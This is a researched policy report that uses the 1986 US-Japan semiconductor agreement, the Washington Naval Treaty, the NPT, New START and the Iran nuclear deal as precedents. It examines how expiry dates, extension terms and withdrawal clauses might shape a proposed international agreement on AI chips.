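Under the agreement, the United States suspended its dumping cases, and Japanese companies reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for each company every quarter. The text is published in *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), a document of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main body of world trade rules before the World Trade Organization.

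In a secret side letter about its own market, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win "at least slightly above 20 percent" of sales in Japan within five years, and considered that this "can be realized" (World and Japan Database, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter*, 1986). The US government treated this wording as a commitment, but the Japanese government did not. Irwin points out that the secrecy helped Japan in this dispute, because American officials could not produce the letter in public.

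For exports to third countries, the published text required Japan only to "monitor, as appropriate" its companies' costs and export prices to prevent dumping. It did not oblige Japan to stop any sale. The two governments also said they did not intend to undermine the interests of third countries. The United States gave a similar reassurance about Pax Silica.

The agreement was to end on 31 July 1991 and had no renewal clause. Either government could leave earlier on 60 days' notice, but only after emergency consultations had failed. Third countries had no part in those consultations.

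### How the price rise reached other countries

The Commerce Department issued the first minimum prices in August 1986, using old production data. By late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled, and it came down only when the department issued the next quarter's figures.

Japanese companies were now selling less in America, so they had more chips than buyers at home wanted, and prices in Japan fell. Brokers bought chips there and resold them in other Asian markets, where American companies were looking for cheaper supplies. Smugglers reportedly drove some into the United States from Canada and Mexico. By Irwin's figures, a car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip made one trip worth $50,000.

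The cheap sales in other countries threatened the American price floor, so Washington pressed Japan to stop them. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to set export prices, but exporters needed its licence under Western controls on sensitive technology. From November 1986 MITI used the licensing system to check prices. In January 1987 it lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, and the number of applications almost doubled. MITI also pressed companies to cut production. According to a Japanese government paper, it asked for cuts of 23 per cent in the first quarter of 1987 and 32 per cent in the second, both relative to the last quarter of 1986.

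The United States still thought Japan was doing too little, so in April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $165 million of this to slow progress in opening Japan's market and $135 million to dumping, the sale of chips at unfairly low prices, in third countries.

Japanese companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely, and by November the United States had lifted the tariffs related to third countries. Production cuts also tend to raise a cost-based minimum price, because they spread a factory's fixed costs over fewer chips.

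Buyers outside the two countries reported the following price increases to a GATT panel. The United States supplied the European figures, which are contract prices from the market research firm Dataquest.

| Market | Chip | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 64K DRAM | $0.50–0.65 (July 1986) | $0.70–0.90 (July 1987) | 30–40% |
| Singapore | DRAMs | $1.80 (before the agreement) | $2.70 or more (about a year later) | 50% |
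| Australia | Memory chips | A$4.16 | A$6.20 (October 1987) | 49% |
| Brazil | 256K memory | Not given | Not given | 10–25% |
| Europe | 256K DRAM | $2.50 (August 1986) | $2.75 (October 1987) | 10% |

In the European series, the size of the price increase depends heavily on the starting date. The price fell to $1.75 in early December 1986 and rose 57 per cent from that low. Japan's figures for exports to Europe, in yen and excluding freight, show the price of a 256K DRAM only about 4 per cent higher in August 1987 than in September 1986.

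None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the agreement, because demand for computers was also recovering and exchange rates were moving. But chip prices normally fall as producers gain experience, so the agreement could have had a large effect even if prices stayed flat. Singapore made this argument, saying that production costs had been dropping sharply while its prices rose.

Economists who studied the agreement thought it had pushed prices up. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argued that the price floor forced companies to reduce capacity and raised world prices. Irwin describes MITI's production cuts as a substitute for cooperation among the Japanese producers, who benefited from the higher prices. One American argument for resisting Japan's chipmakers, which Flamm (1993) examined, was that they might gain monopoly power and then collude. Yet the agreement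 gave the Japanese government a reason to organise the kind of limits on output that a cartel would want.

Buyers also had to wait longer for chips. Singapore said delivery times had grown from the usual four to six weeks to as much as three months, and that small assembly firms without long-term contracts suffered most. Chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, also outside the agreement, gained because they could expand when Japanese chips became scarcer and more expensive.

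### The complaint against Japan

The European Community brought the agreement before GATT in October 1986. GATT's Council set up a panel on 15 April 1987, two days before the American tariffs took effect. At the same meeting, Japan said it would seek GATT consultations if the United States imposed the tariffs (Raghavan, 1987, *GATT Panel to Look into U.S.-Japan Chips Agreement*).

The complaint was against Japan alone. The Community argued that the controls on sales to third countries restricted exports, that Japan was favouring American chips in its own market, and that both policies lacked transparency. The panel's report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (GATT, 1988), upheld only the claim about export restrictions.

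Article XI of GATT forbids governments from restricting exports by means other than duties, taxes or charges. An earlier decision had applied the rule to minimum import prices, and the panel saw no reason to treat minimum export prices differently. Japan argued that it had no minimum price. It said that MITI only monitored prices, that its requests were not legally binding, and that it had never refused a licence because a price was too low.

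The panel rejected this defence because Article XI refers to "measures", which need not be laws. A non-binding request could count if companies had sufficient reason to comply and if the restriction depended essentially on government action. Japanese chipmakers knew that their government had made a promise to Washington, and that MITI had the data to identify any company selling below cost. They had also kept producing and selling freely in late 1986, before MITI increased the pressure. Japan itself had argued in an earlier dispute over farm imports that it did not matter whether government measures were mandatory if they were effective.

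The panel found that the licensing delays of up to three months were a second breach. It found no evidence that Japan favoured American chips, since sales in Japan of chips from other foreign countries had grown faster than sales of American chips. It declined to rule that only an importing country may act against dumping, because the GATT article on dumping did not mention action by exporting countries.

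The panel found only "some evidence" of higher export prices, but this did not weaken the Community's case, because GATT panels presumed that a breach of the rules harmed the complaining party. If the Community had needed to prove how much of the price rise came from the agreement, it might well have lost.

Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had asked for an end to the whole agreement, but the panel recommended only that Japan change its export measures, which left the minimum prices in the United States unaffected. According to SUNS (1988), American officials interpreted the ruling as applying to Japan's methods, not to the two countries' arrangements on third-country dumping. Hong Kong objected that no single member could decide what the ruling meant.

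Japan had to satisfy the European Community without provoking the United States. In the Los Angeles Times article *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*, a MITI official called a solution acceptable to both "almost impossible". Japan had still not finished changing its monitoring in June 1988, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC 1988).

*Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that Japan told the GATT Council in March 1989 that it would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country. MITI could still learn who had sold cheaply, but it could no longer hold up a sale while it checked. This was a smaller change than the end to monitoring that Irwin says Japan announced.

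European chip buyers may have gained little from the Community's successful GATT complaint. In 1989 the Community and Japan made their own agreement setting minimum prices for Japanese chips sold in Europe. The Community also had chipmakers who wanted protection, and it seems to have objected more to other governments setting prices than to the high prices themselves.

### Renewal in 1991 and replacement in 1996

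As the expiry date approached, Senator Baucus said that the agreement had stopped dumping but that foreign chipmakers still had far less than 20 per cent of Japan's market (Senate Finance Committee, 1991). Japan was reluctant to renew. In May, a Japanese official said that dumping in third countries was the only major point still open (Los Angeles Times, *Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Accord Near*).

American computer makers wanted cheaper chips, and in 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group to oppose the agreement. Irwin credits the computer makers with forcing negotiators to drop the antidumping provisions in 1991. The new agreement, dated to 4 June in Bartl's *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (2015), moved the 20 per cent target from the side letter into the text. Some commitment on dumping apparently remained, because the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted the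 US trade representative, Carla Hills, as saying the agreement would "deter injurious dumping". The United States dropped the last of its 1987 tariffs.

Foreign chipmakers' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 per cent just before the first agreement to 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992. It later passed 29 per cent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, which attributed the rise to joint ventures between American and Japanese companies. Heritage was campaigning against renewal, so its explanation calls for some caution, but the rise well past the 20 per cent target suggests that the target was no longer having much effect.

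Before the second term ended in July 1996, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrengement* that the agreement had "completed its role" and needed no extension. The two countries replaced it with a joint statement. The US government's Trade Compliance Center lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission as the original parties to a successor statement in 1999. China and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) joined later. The later statements called for semiconductor trade without barriers and for success to depend on competitiveness, not government intervention.

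### What the expiry date changed

The first corrections for third countries came from a wider reform of Japan's export controls and from the panel's ruling, not from the agreement's expiry date. As part of the reform, Japan separated its price checks from export licensing in November 1987, while the panel was examining the delays. The change of March 1989 followed from the ruling. Without the ruling, Japan could have gone on checking prices before export until the agreement expired in July 1991.

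Even so, that change came 30 months after the two governments signed, about halfway through the term. A three-year agreement on AI would have had only six months left by then.

The expiry date did more to bring about the 1991 changes. The two governments could have amended the agreement at any time, but Irwin explains that Washington was unlikely to reopen it early because, once it existed, even officials who had opposed it wanted to enforce it to protect American credibility. The deadline forced a new decision, and by then the computer makers had organised. Foreign chip buyers also wanted lower prices but had no comparable influence in Washington, so they benefited largely because American companies wanted the same thing.

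The chipmakers also used the deadline to get a firmer market-share target. Because the arrangement was due to expire in 1996, Japan could end it by declining to renew, without having to withdraw or accuse the United States of anything. By then, foreign sales had grown, which made the refusal much easier to defend than it would have been in 1991.

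## Arms treaties that lapsed, were extended or became permanent

Japan ended the chip agreement in 1996 by declining to renew it. In December 1934 it had given notice that ended a much bigger agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty, for all five parties. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made it permanent after its initial 25-year term. The United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, for five years and then let it expire in February 2026.

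### A pause in battleship building

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped all five navies and listed the ships to be scrapped, many of them still under construction. The limits in the table come from the official text published by the UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924). The treaty defined a "capital ship" as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches, which in practice meant a battleship or battlecruiser.

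| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Unfinished capital ships to scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 4, building or planned |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 6, plus 8 not yet begun |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None listed |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None listed |

The three largest navies therefore had a ratio of 5:5:3. Each could keep two of its ships due to be scrapped by turning them into aircraft carriers. No party could start a new capital ship until November 1931, except that Britain could build two straight away and France and Italy could begin replacing old ships in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy, according to NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval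 Armament*.

The 1922 treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but it did not limit how many a navy could have, so the navies competed by building cruisers close to both limits. France had declared when it ratified the treaty that the ratios could not be extended to other types of ship. Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930, and France and Italy did not accept those totals.

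Countries outside the treaty had no duties under it, but it restricted what they could buy from its parties. A party's shipyards could build a warship for a non-party only within the size and gun limits for the parties' own ships. The party also had to tell the others when it signed the contract and laid the keel. No party could sell or give an existing warship to a foreign navy.

### Japan's notice and the end of the pause

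Under Article XXIII, the treaty would "remain in force until the 31st December, 1936". It would then continue unless a party had given two years' notice, and notice from one party would end it for all five. Parties had no general right to leave earlier, though a party at war could suspend most of its duties if it considered its naval defence affected.

Japan wanted equality with the two larger navies, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice to end the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Time reported that the world had long expected this.

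Japan gave notice less than 13 years after the treaty was signed, and the treaty ended just under 15 years after the signing. The appendix to Finke's paper wrongly places Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period". Finke also writes that parties could give notice only after about 14 years, but they could give it earlier, although the treaty could not end before December 1936.

The two years' notice gave the others time to negotiate. Article XXIII required a conference within a year of the notice, and the five parties met in London in December 1935. Japan walked out the following month. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty that limited the size of individual ships but not the total size of a navy. Under the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the treaty was to last until the end of 1942 and Britain was to start talks on a replacement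 in late 1940, by which time it had been at war for a year.

Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the pause, and of three more by the end of July. The United States began one in October, and in November Japan began the *Yamato*, which was far larger than the old 35,000-ton limit. The three navies started seven battleships in 1937, after starting none between 1923 and 1936. The treaty had barred the parties from laying keels but not from preparing to do so, so Britain was able to design and order its first two ships before the treaty expired and begin building them immediately afterward.

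It's harder to say how much building the treaty prevented. The scrapping lists show that it stopped at least 19 capital ships already under construction, 13 American and six Japanese, although four of those became aircraft carriers. The later years of the pause coincided with the Depression, when governments had less money for battleships anyway.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

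The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other parties accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article VI, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, had been reluctant to renounce them permanently while others kept theirs. The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore settled on a first term of 25 years. Under Article X, a conference would then decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority vote would bind all the parties. Governments did not have to ratify the result, because the treaty they had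 already ratified provided for the decision.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not list immediate expiry as an option, but the treaty could have ended after a single further period, which gave countries that wanted faster disarmament something to bargain with. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states proposed a series of 25-year periods when the conference met in New York in April 1995. Canada collected signatures for a permanent extension and won the support of a majority of the parties.

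The nuclear-weapon states could probably have won a vote, but they wanted wider agreement because opposition from a large minority would have weakened the treaty. South Africa proposed combining the extension with principles on disarmament and a stronger review process, and on 11 May the conference adopted the package without a vote.

The non-nuclear states obtained a promise to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and to begin talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Review conferences would continue every five years, with more preparation between them. For the Arab states, the conference adopted a resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia that called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

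The permanent extension did not depend on governments keeping any of these promises. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Governments have not agreed to ban the production of weapons material, nor have they created the Middle East zone.

### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

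Critics of the 1995 decision to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their best bargaining tool for promises they could not enforce. With another fixed term, the nuclear-weapon states would have had to show some progress on disarmament before the next decision on extension. Under a permanent treaty, a disappointed government can complain at a review conference or withdraw, and withdrawing could encourage its neighbours to build nuclear weapons.

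The recent review conferences support part of this argument. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Its chairman did not say who had blocked a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran's nuclear programme, while the Japanese news agency Jiji, in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), cites disagreements over disarmament. The last draft no longer directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided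 in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

But the non-nuclear states may have had little leverage to lose. Most of them wanted the treaty to survive because it restrained their neighbours, so a threat to let it lapse would have been hard to believe. The United States and Russia also continued to reduce their arsenals after 1995. The preamble of New START commits them to fulfilling Article VI, which suggests the promise still had some force without a deadline, though saving money and limiting each other's weapons were also good reasons to sign.

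If the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been extended in 1995 for a second 25-year term instead of indefinitely, that term would have ended in 2020. The pandemic delayed that year's review conference until August 2022, when Russia blocked the final document over references to the war in Ukraine. Under the majority rule of 1995, Russia could not have blocked an extension by itself, but governments would have had to settle the treaty's future during the war, and its opponents would have had another chance to weaken it. Because the extension was indefinite, the failed conferences damaged the treaty's standing but did not affect its duration.

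### The "extraordinary events" clause

The NPT is permanent, but Article X lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, the same condition as in MIRI's draft. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and explain what the events are. Finke's appendix wrongly gives the notice period as six months.

The state that wants to leave judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. The other parties can reject its reasons, but Article X doesn't appoint anyone to rule on them. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said that treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states.

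North Korea is the only country to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in March 1993 during a dispute over inspections. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, and blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

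Many governments do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. According to Finke, the United States is among those that consider the country in violation of the treaty. The parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

The three-month notice period allowed time in 1993 for diplomacy that kept North Korea in the treaty for almost ten years. In 2003 North Korea claimed that it could restart its old notice, which left almost no time for diplomacy. A stricter rule on restarting notices might have preserved the other parties' three months, but it probably wouldn't have kept North Korea in. Article X also doesn't require a departing state to give up nuclear equipment that it acquired as a member. MIRI's draft is meant to close the same gap for AI chips.

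### New START's single extension

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* limits each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total. Both countries had seven years to reach these limits and did so by February 2018.

The treaty was to last ten years, with an extension of "no more than five years" if both parties agreed. The text did not provide for a second extension. Either party could also leave on three months' notice under the extraordinary events clause.

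The Obama administration briefly considered seeking an extension of New START before it left office but did not raise it with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The first Trump administration wanted to include China, cover smaller, shorter-range nuclear weapons and toughen verification. Talks broke down late in Trump's term, The Moscow Times (2021) reported.

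President Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before New START was due to expire, and soon agreed with President Putin to extend it for the full five years. The United States did not need another Senate vote because the text the Senate had approved in December 2010 already included the option to extend. That vote was 71 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). Russia passed a new law, which Putin signed in late January, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

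The New START extension took effect on 3 February (NTI, *New START Treaty*), two days before the treaty was due to expire. Finke wrongly gives the gap as a month. The treaty would almost certainly have lapsed if the Senate had needed to debate the extension, because it had taken more than eight months and over 20 hearings to approve the treaty originally.

The extension kept the limits in force for five more years, without inspections. Each country's inspectors had stopped visiting the other's nuclear bases in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries could still use satellites to monitor each other, and they exchanged data about their forces until 2023.

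On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The treaty had no suspension clause, and Russia did not use the withdrawal clause, so the numerical limits formally remained in force. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would stay within the limits, and the United States said the same about its own forces.

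### Why the limits were not extended again

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

The two countries had already used the only extension the treaty allowed. A further formal extension would have required an amendment, which needed the same approval as the original treaty, including a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. They could instead have promised to observe the limits without a treaty, as Putin had proposed. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed an informal arrangement of at least six months, but Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension could only be formal.

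American officials also had doubts about the limits themselves. Trump called New START a "bad deal" that Russia was violating. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said an extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), he objected to a treaty with only one other nuclear power and pointed to China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia wanted any new talks to include Britain and France.

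China was not a party to New START and had never agreed to limit its arsenal, which had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. That was still far below the American and Russian totals, but it changed what Washington was willing to accept from Moscow and made the treaty hard to renew.

### Limits, inspections and talks since February 2026

The United States and Russia now have no binding limits on the size of their nuclear arsenals and no inspections. Experts estimated that each country had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads when New START expired. This does not show that either had exceeded the treaty's cap, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

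The day after the treaty expired, Peskov said that both governments saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. They had also agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported no dialogue on arms control and said that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In October Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that there were still no negotiations, nor even a tacit understanding to keep the old limits. A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war remain in force, but they do not cap weapons.

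Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Beijing has long insisted that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts before it accepts limits, but that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each. Equal limits for all three countries near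 those levels would allow China to expand its arsenal about eightfold, while unequal limits would require it to accept a permanent disadvantage like the one Japan rejected in 1934.

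## The Iran nuclear deal: staggered expiry dates and the return of sanctions

The Iran nuclear deal had limits that ended at different times over 25 years, whereas New START's limits all ended on the same day. Iran reached the deal in July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously (UN, 2015) and attached the full text to *Resolution 2231* (2015).

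Most of the limits concerned enrichment. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, to a few per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. Under the deal Iran cut its installed centrifuges by two-thirds to 6,104, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American group that supported the agreement. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them.

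### Six lengths and two starting dates

The deal counted the time limits on the UN's restrictions from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, and those on most of Iran's nuclear duties from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The table gives the dates on which the main provisions would have ended if the deal had survived.

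| Length | Runs from | What ends | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Adoption Day | UN restrictions on trade in major conventional arms | October 2020 |
| 8 years | Adoption Day | UN restrictions on missile technology; UN asset freezes | October 2023 |
| 10 years | Adoption Day | Resolution 2231 itself, including snapback | October 2025 |
| 10 years | Implementation Day | Cap of 5,060 enriching centrifuges, all of an old model | January 2026 |
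| 15 years | Implementation Day | Enrichment cap of 3.67%; stockpile cap of 300 kg; ban on enrichment at Fordow | January 2031 |
| 20 years | Implementation Day | Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| 25 years | Implementation Day | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| No end date | – | Ban on listed weapons work, such as simulating nuclear explosions | None |

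The deal's preface describes this phasing as a way to build trust. The other governments expected to "gain confidence" gradually that Iran's programme was peaceful, and Iran expected to move "at a reasonable pace" to commercial enrichment. The preface doesn't explain the individual lengths, but the order makes sense. Iran wanted an enrichment industry, and each extra year of a cap on centrifuges delayed it. Letting inspectors count centrifuge parts and track ore was a much smaller concession, and it made a secret plant harder to supply.

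The sanctions relief also came in stages. At first the United States would only stop applying its sanctions. After eight years the US government would ask Congress to end them, and Iran's government would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access.

The five-year and eight-year UN restrictions would end early if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Otherwise they would end on schedule, even if the agency still had doubts.

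Snapback, the main penalty, was due to expire three months before the cap on centrifuges and more than five years before the cap on enrichment levels. If Iran had broken either cap after that, the other governments could have imposed their own sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed new UN sanctions.

### Could Iran simply wait?

Critics of the deal, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran could obey every rule, wait for the limits to end and then legally build a huge enrichment industry. The text partly supports their argument. It allowed Iran, in the ninth and tenth years, to make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, though without their rotors. Iran could therefore have had up to 800 nearly complete machines by January 2026, after which it could make them with rotors.

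The critics worried about breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year during the deal's first decade. A large commercial industry would have shortened it again. In July 2024, after the deal had collapsed, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks. These estimates leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

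Defenders replied that Iran would not have accepted a longer term, and that the inspections would outlast the limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid Iran from building a bomb.

Talks in 2026 give some support to the claim about what Iran would accept. In April, after the United States and Israel had bombed Iran in two different years, Washington asked for a 20-year halt to enrichment and Iran offered five years, according to Lidovky.cz's *USA ustupují. Při jednáních požádaly Írán o pozastavení obohacování uranu*, which cites American newspapers. NDTV Profit's *US Seeks 20-Year Freeze On Iran Uranium Enrichment* also reported that Iran wanted a term of less than ten years. A complete halt is stricter than the 2015 cap, so the lengths aren't directly comparable, but Iran's five years would have ended in 2031, the same year as the old deal's cap on enrichment levels.

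The argument about inspections has held up less well. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a British diplomat told the Security Council that Iran has not applied the Additional Protocol since 2021. Longer-lasting inspection duties would have helped if the limits had expired on schedule and Iran had stayed in the deal, but they did not help once Iran stopped meeting its commitments.

### The American exit

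President Trump left the deal in May 2018, 28 months after Implementation Day and more than two years before the first expiry date. He called the sunset clauses unacceptable and restored American sanctions. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within the main limits.

Unlike the arms treaties, the deal had no withdrawal clause or notice period. It did have a dispute process, and a government that still thought another side was in serious breach at the end of it could stop meeting its own commitments. The United States left without completing that process. In a letter published by the UN (2020), the United States called the deal a "non-binding political arrangement", which would mean it did not have to give anyone notice.

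Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. It passed the 300-kilogram stockpile cap in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, when the 3.67 per cent cap still had almost ten years to run. The most important limits therefore failed because of the American exit and Iran's response to it, not because they expired. It is unknown whether Iran would otherwise have waited for the limits to expire and then expanded its programme.

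The expiry dates were one of Trump's stated reasons for leaving the deal. He might well have left even if the limits had lasted longer, because he also objected that the deal didn't restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

### How snapback reversed the veto

Under snapback, one participant could bring back the UN sanctions that the Council had lifted. The deal and Resolution 2231 laid out these steps:

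1. A participant complains to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission, foreign ministers and an optional advisory board have about five weeks to settle the matter, unless they agree on more time.
2. If they fail, the participant notifies the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
3. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
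4. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution, six older sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The participant that complained can stop the process during the 30 days by telling the Council that the problem has been resolved.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia could normally protect Iran by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, however, the vote was on keeping the sanctions relief, so a Russian veto would only have helped bring the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could complain about Iran and then veto the resolution to keep the relief. Germany has no veto, so it could start the process but would have needed other members to block the resolution.

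Under the resolution, sanctions would return if a participant complained and the Council did not vote to continue the relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) says the Council "determined" that Iran had broken the deal, but the resolution did not require that finding.

Resolution 2231 bound every UN member, so countries that had no part in the deal would also have to enforce the restored sanctions. To limit the harm to their companies, the Council ruled out penalties for earlier business that the deal had allowed. Contracts still running had less protection, because companies could carry them out only in ways that the restored sanctions also allowed.

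### The race against October 2025

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a right that it kept after leaving. Most Council members disagreed, and the UN sanctions did not return then. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and nobody disputed their right to complain until Russia and China did.

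Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then shut inspectors out of the damaged ones. Snapback would expire on 18 October, and the process took 30 days, so the three governments had to notify the Council by about 17 September. They did so on 28 August.

They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran fully restored inspections and committed to talks with the United States, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. An Iranian source said Iran would negotiate only if Washington guaranteed not to attack during the talks. In September Iran reached an inspection agreement with the IAEA in Egypt, but its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the agreement would lapse if the UN sanctions returned, Reporter.gr reported.

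On 19 September the resolution to continue relief received four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026, with a further extension possible, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The Europeans had offered the same six-month extension, but with conditions. The Council rejected the Russian and Chinese proposal on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day.

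Without an end date for snapback, the Europeans could have waited to see whether Iran let the inspectors in. But if they had waited past mid-September, they would have lost their main threat unless the Council agreed to an extension. The end date gave Iran a reason to offer just enough to get past October. The return of sanctions also cancelled the planned end of the Council's involvement, and the restored resolutions have no ten-year limit.

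### Was it valid?

Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. According to the UN's record of a Council debate in March 2026, Russia argued that Britain, France and Germany had lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal themselves. Russia and China also blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Another objection, in a letter published by the UN (2025), is that a government must refer its complaint to the deal's own dispute process before it notifies the Council.

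The three European governments had started that process in January 2020, but whether they had completed it was open to dispute. Under the deal, a government is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the process. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the participants to settle disputes that way, and it contains no rule that a participant in breach loses its right to complain. I think the Europeans have the better case on the wording, though Russia and China have a real argument about the missing steps. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force.

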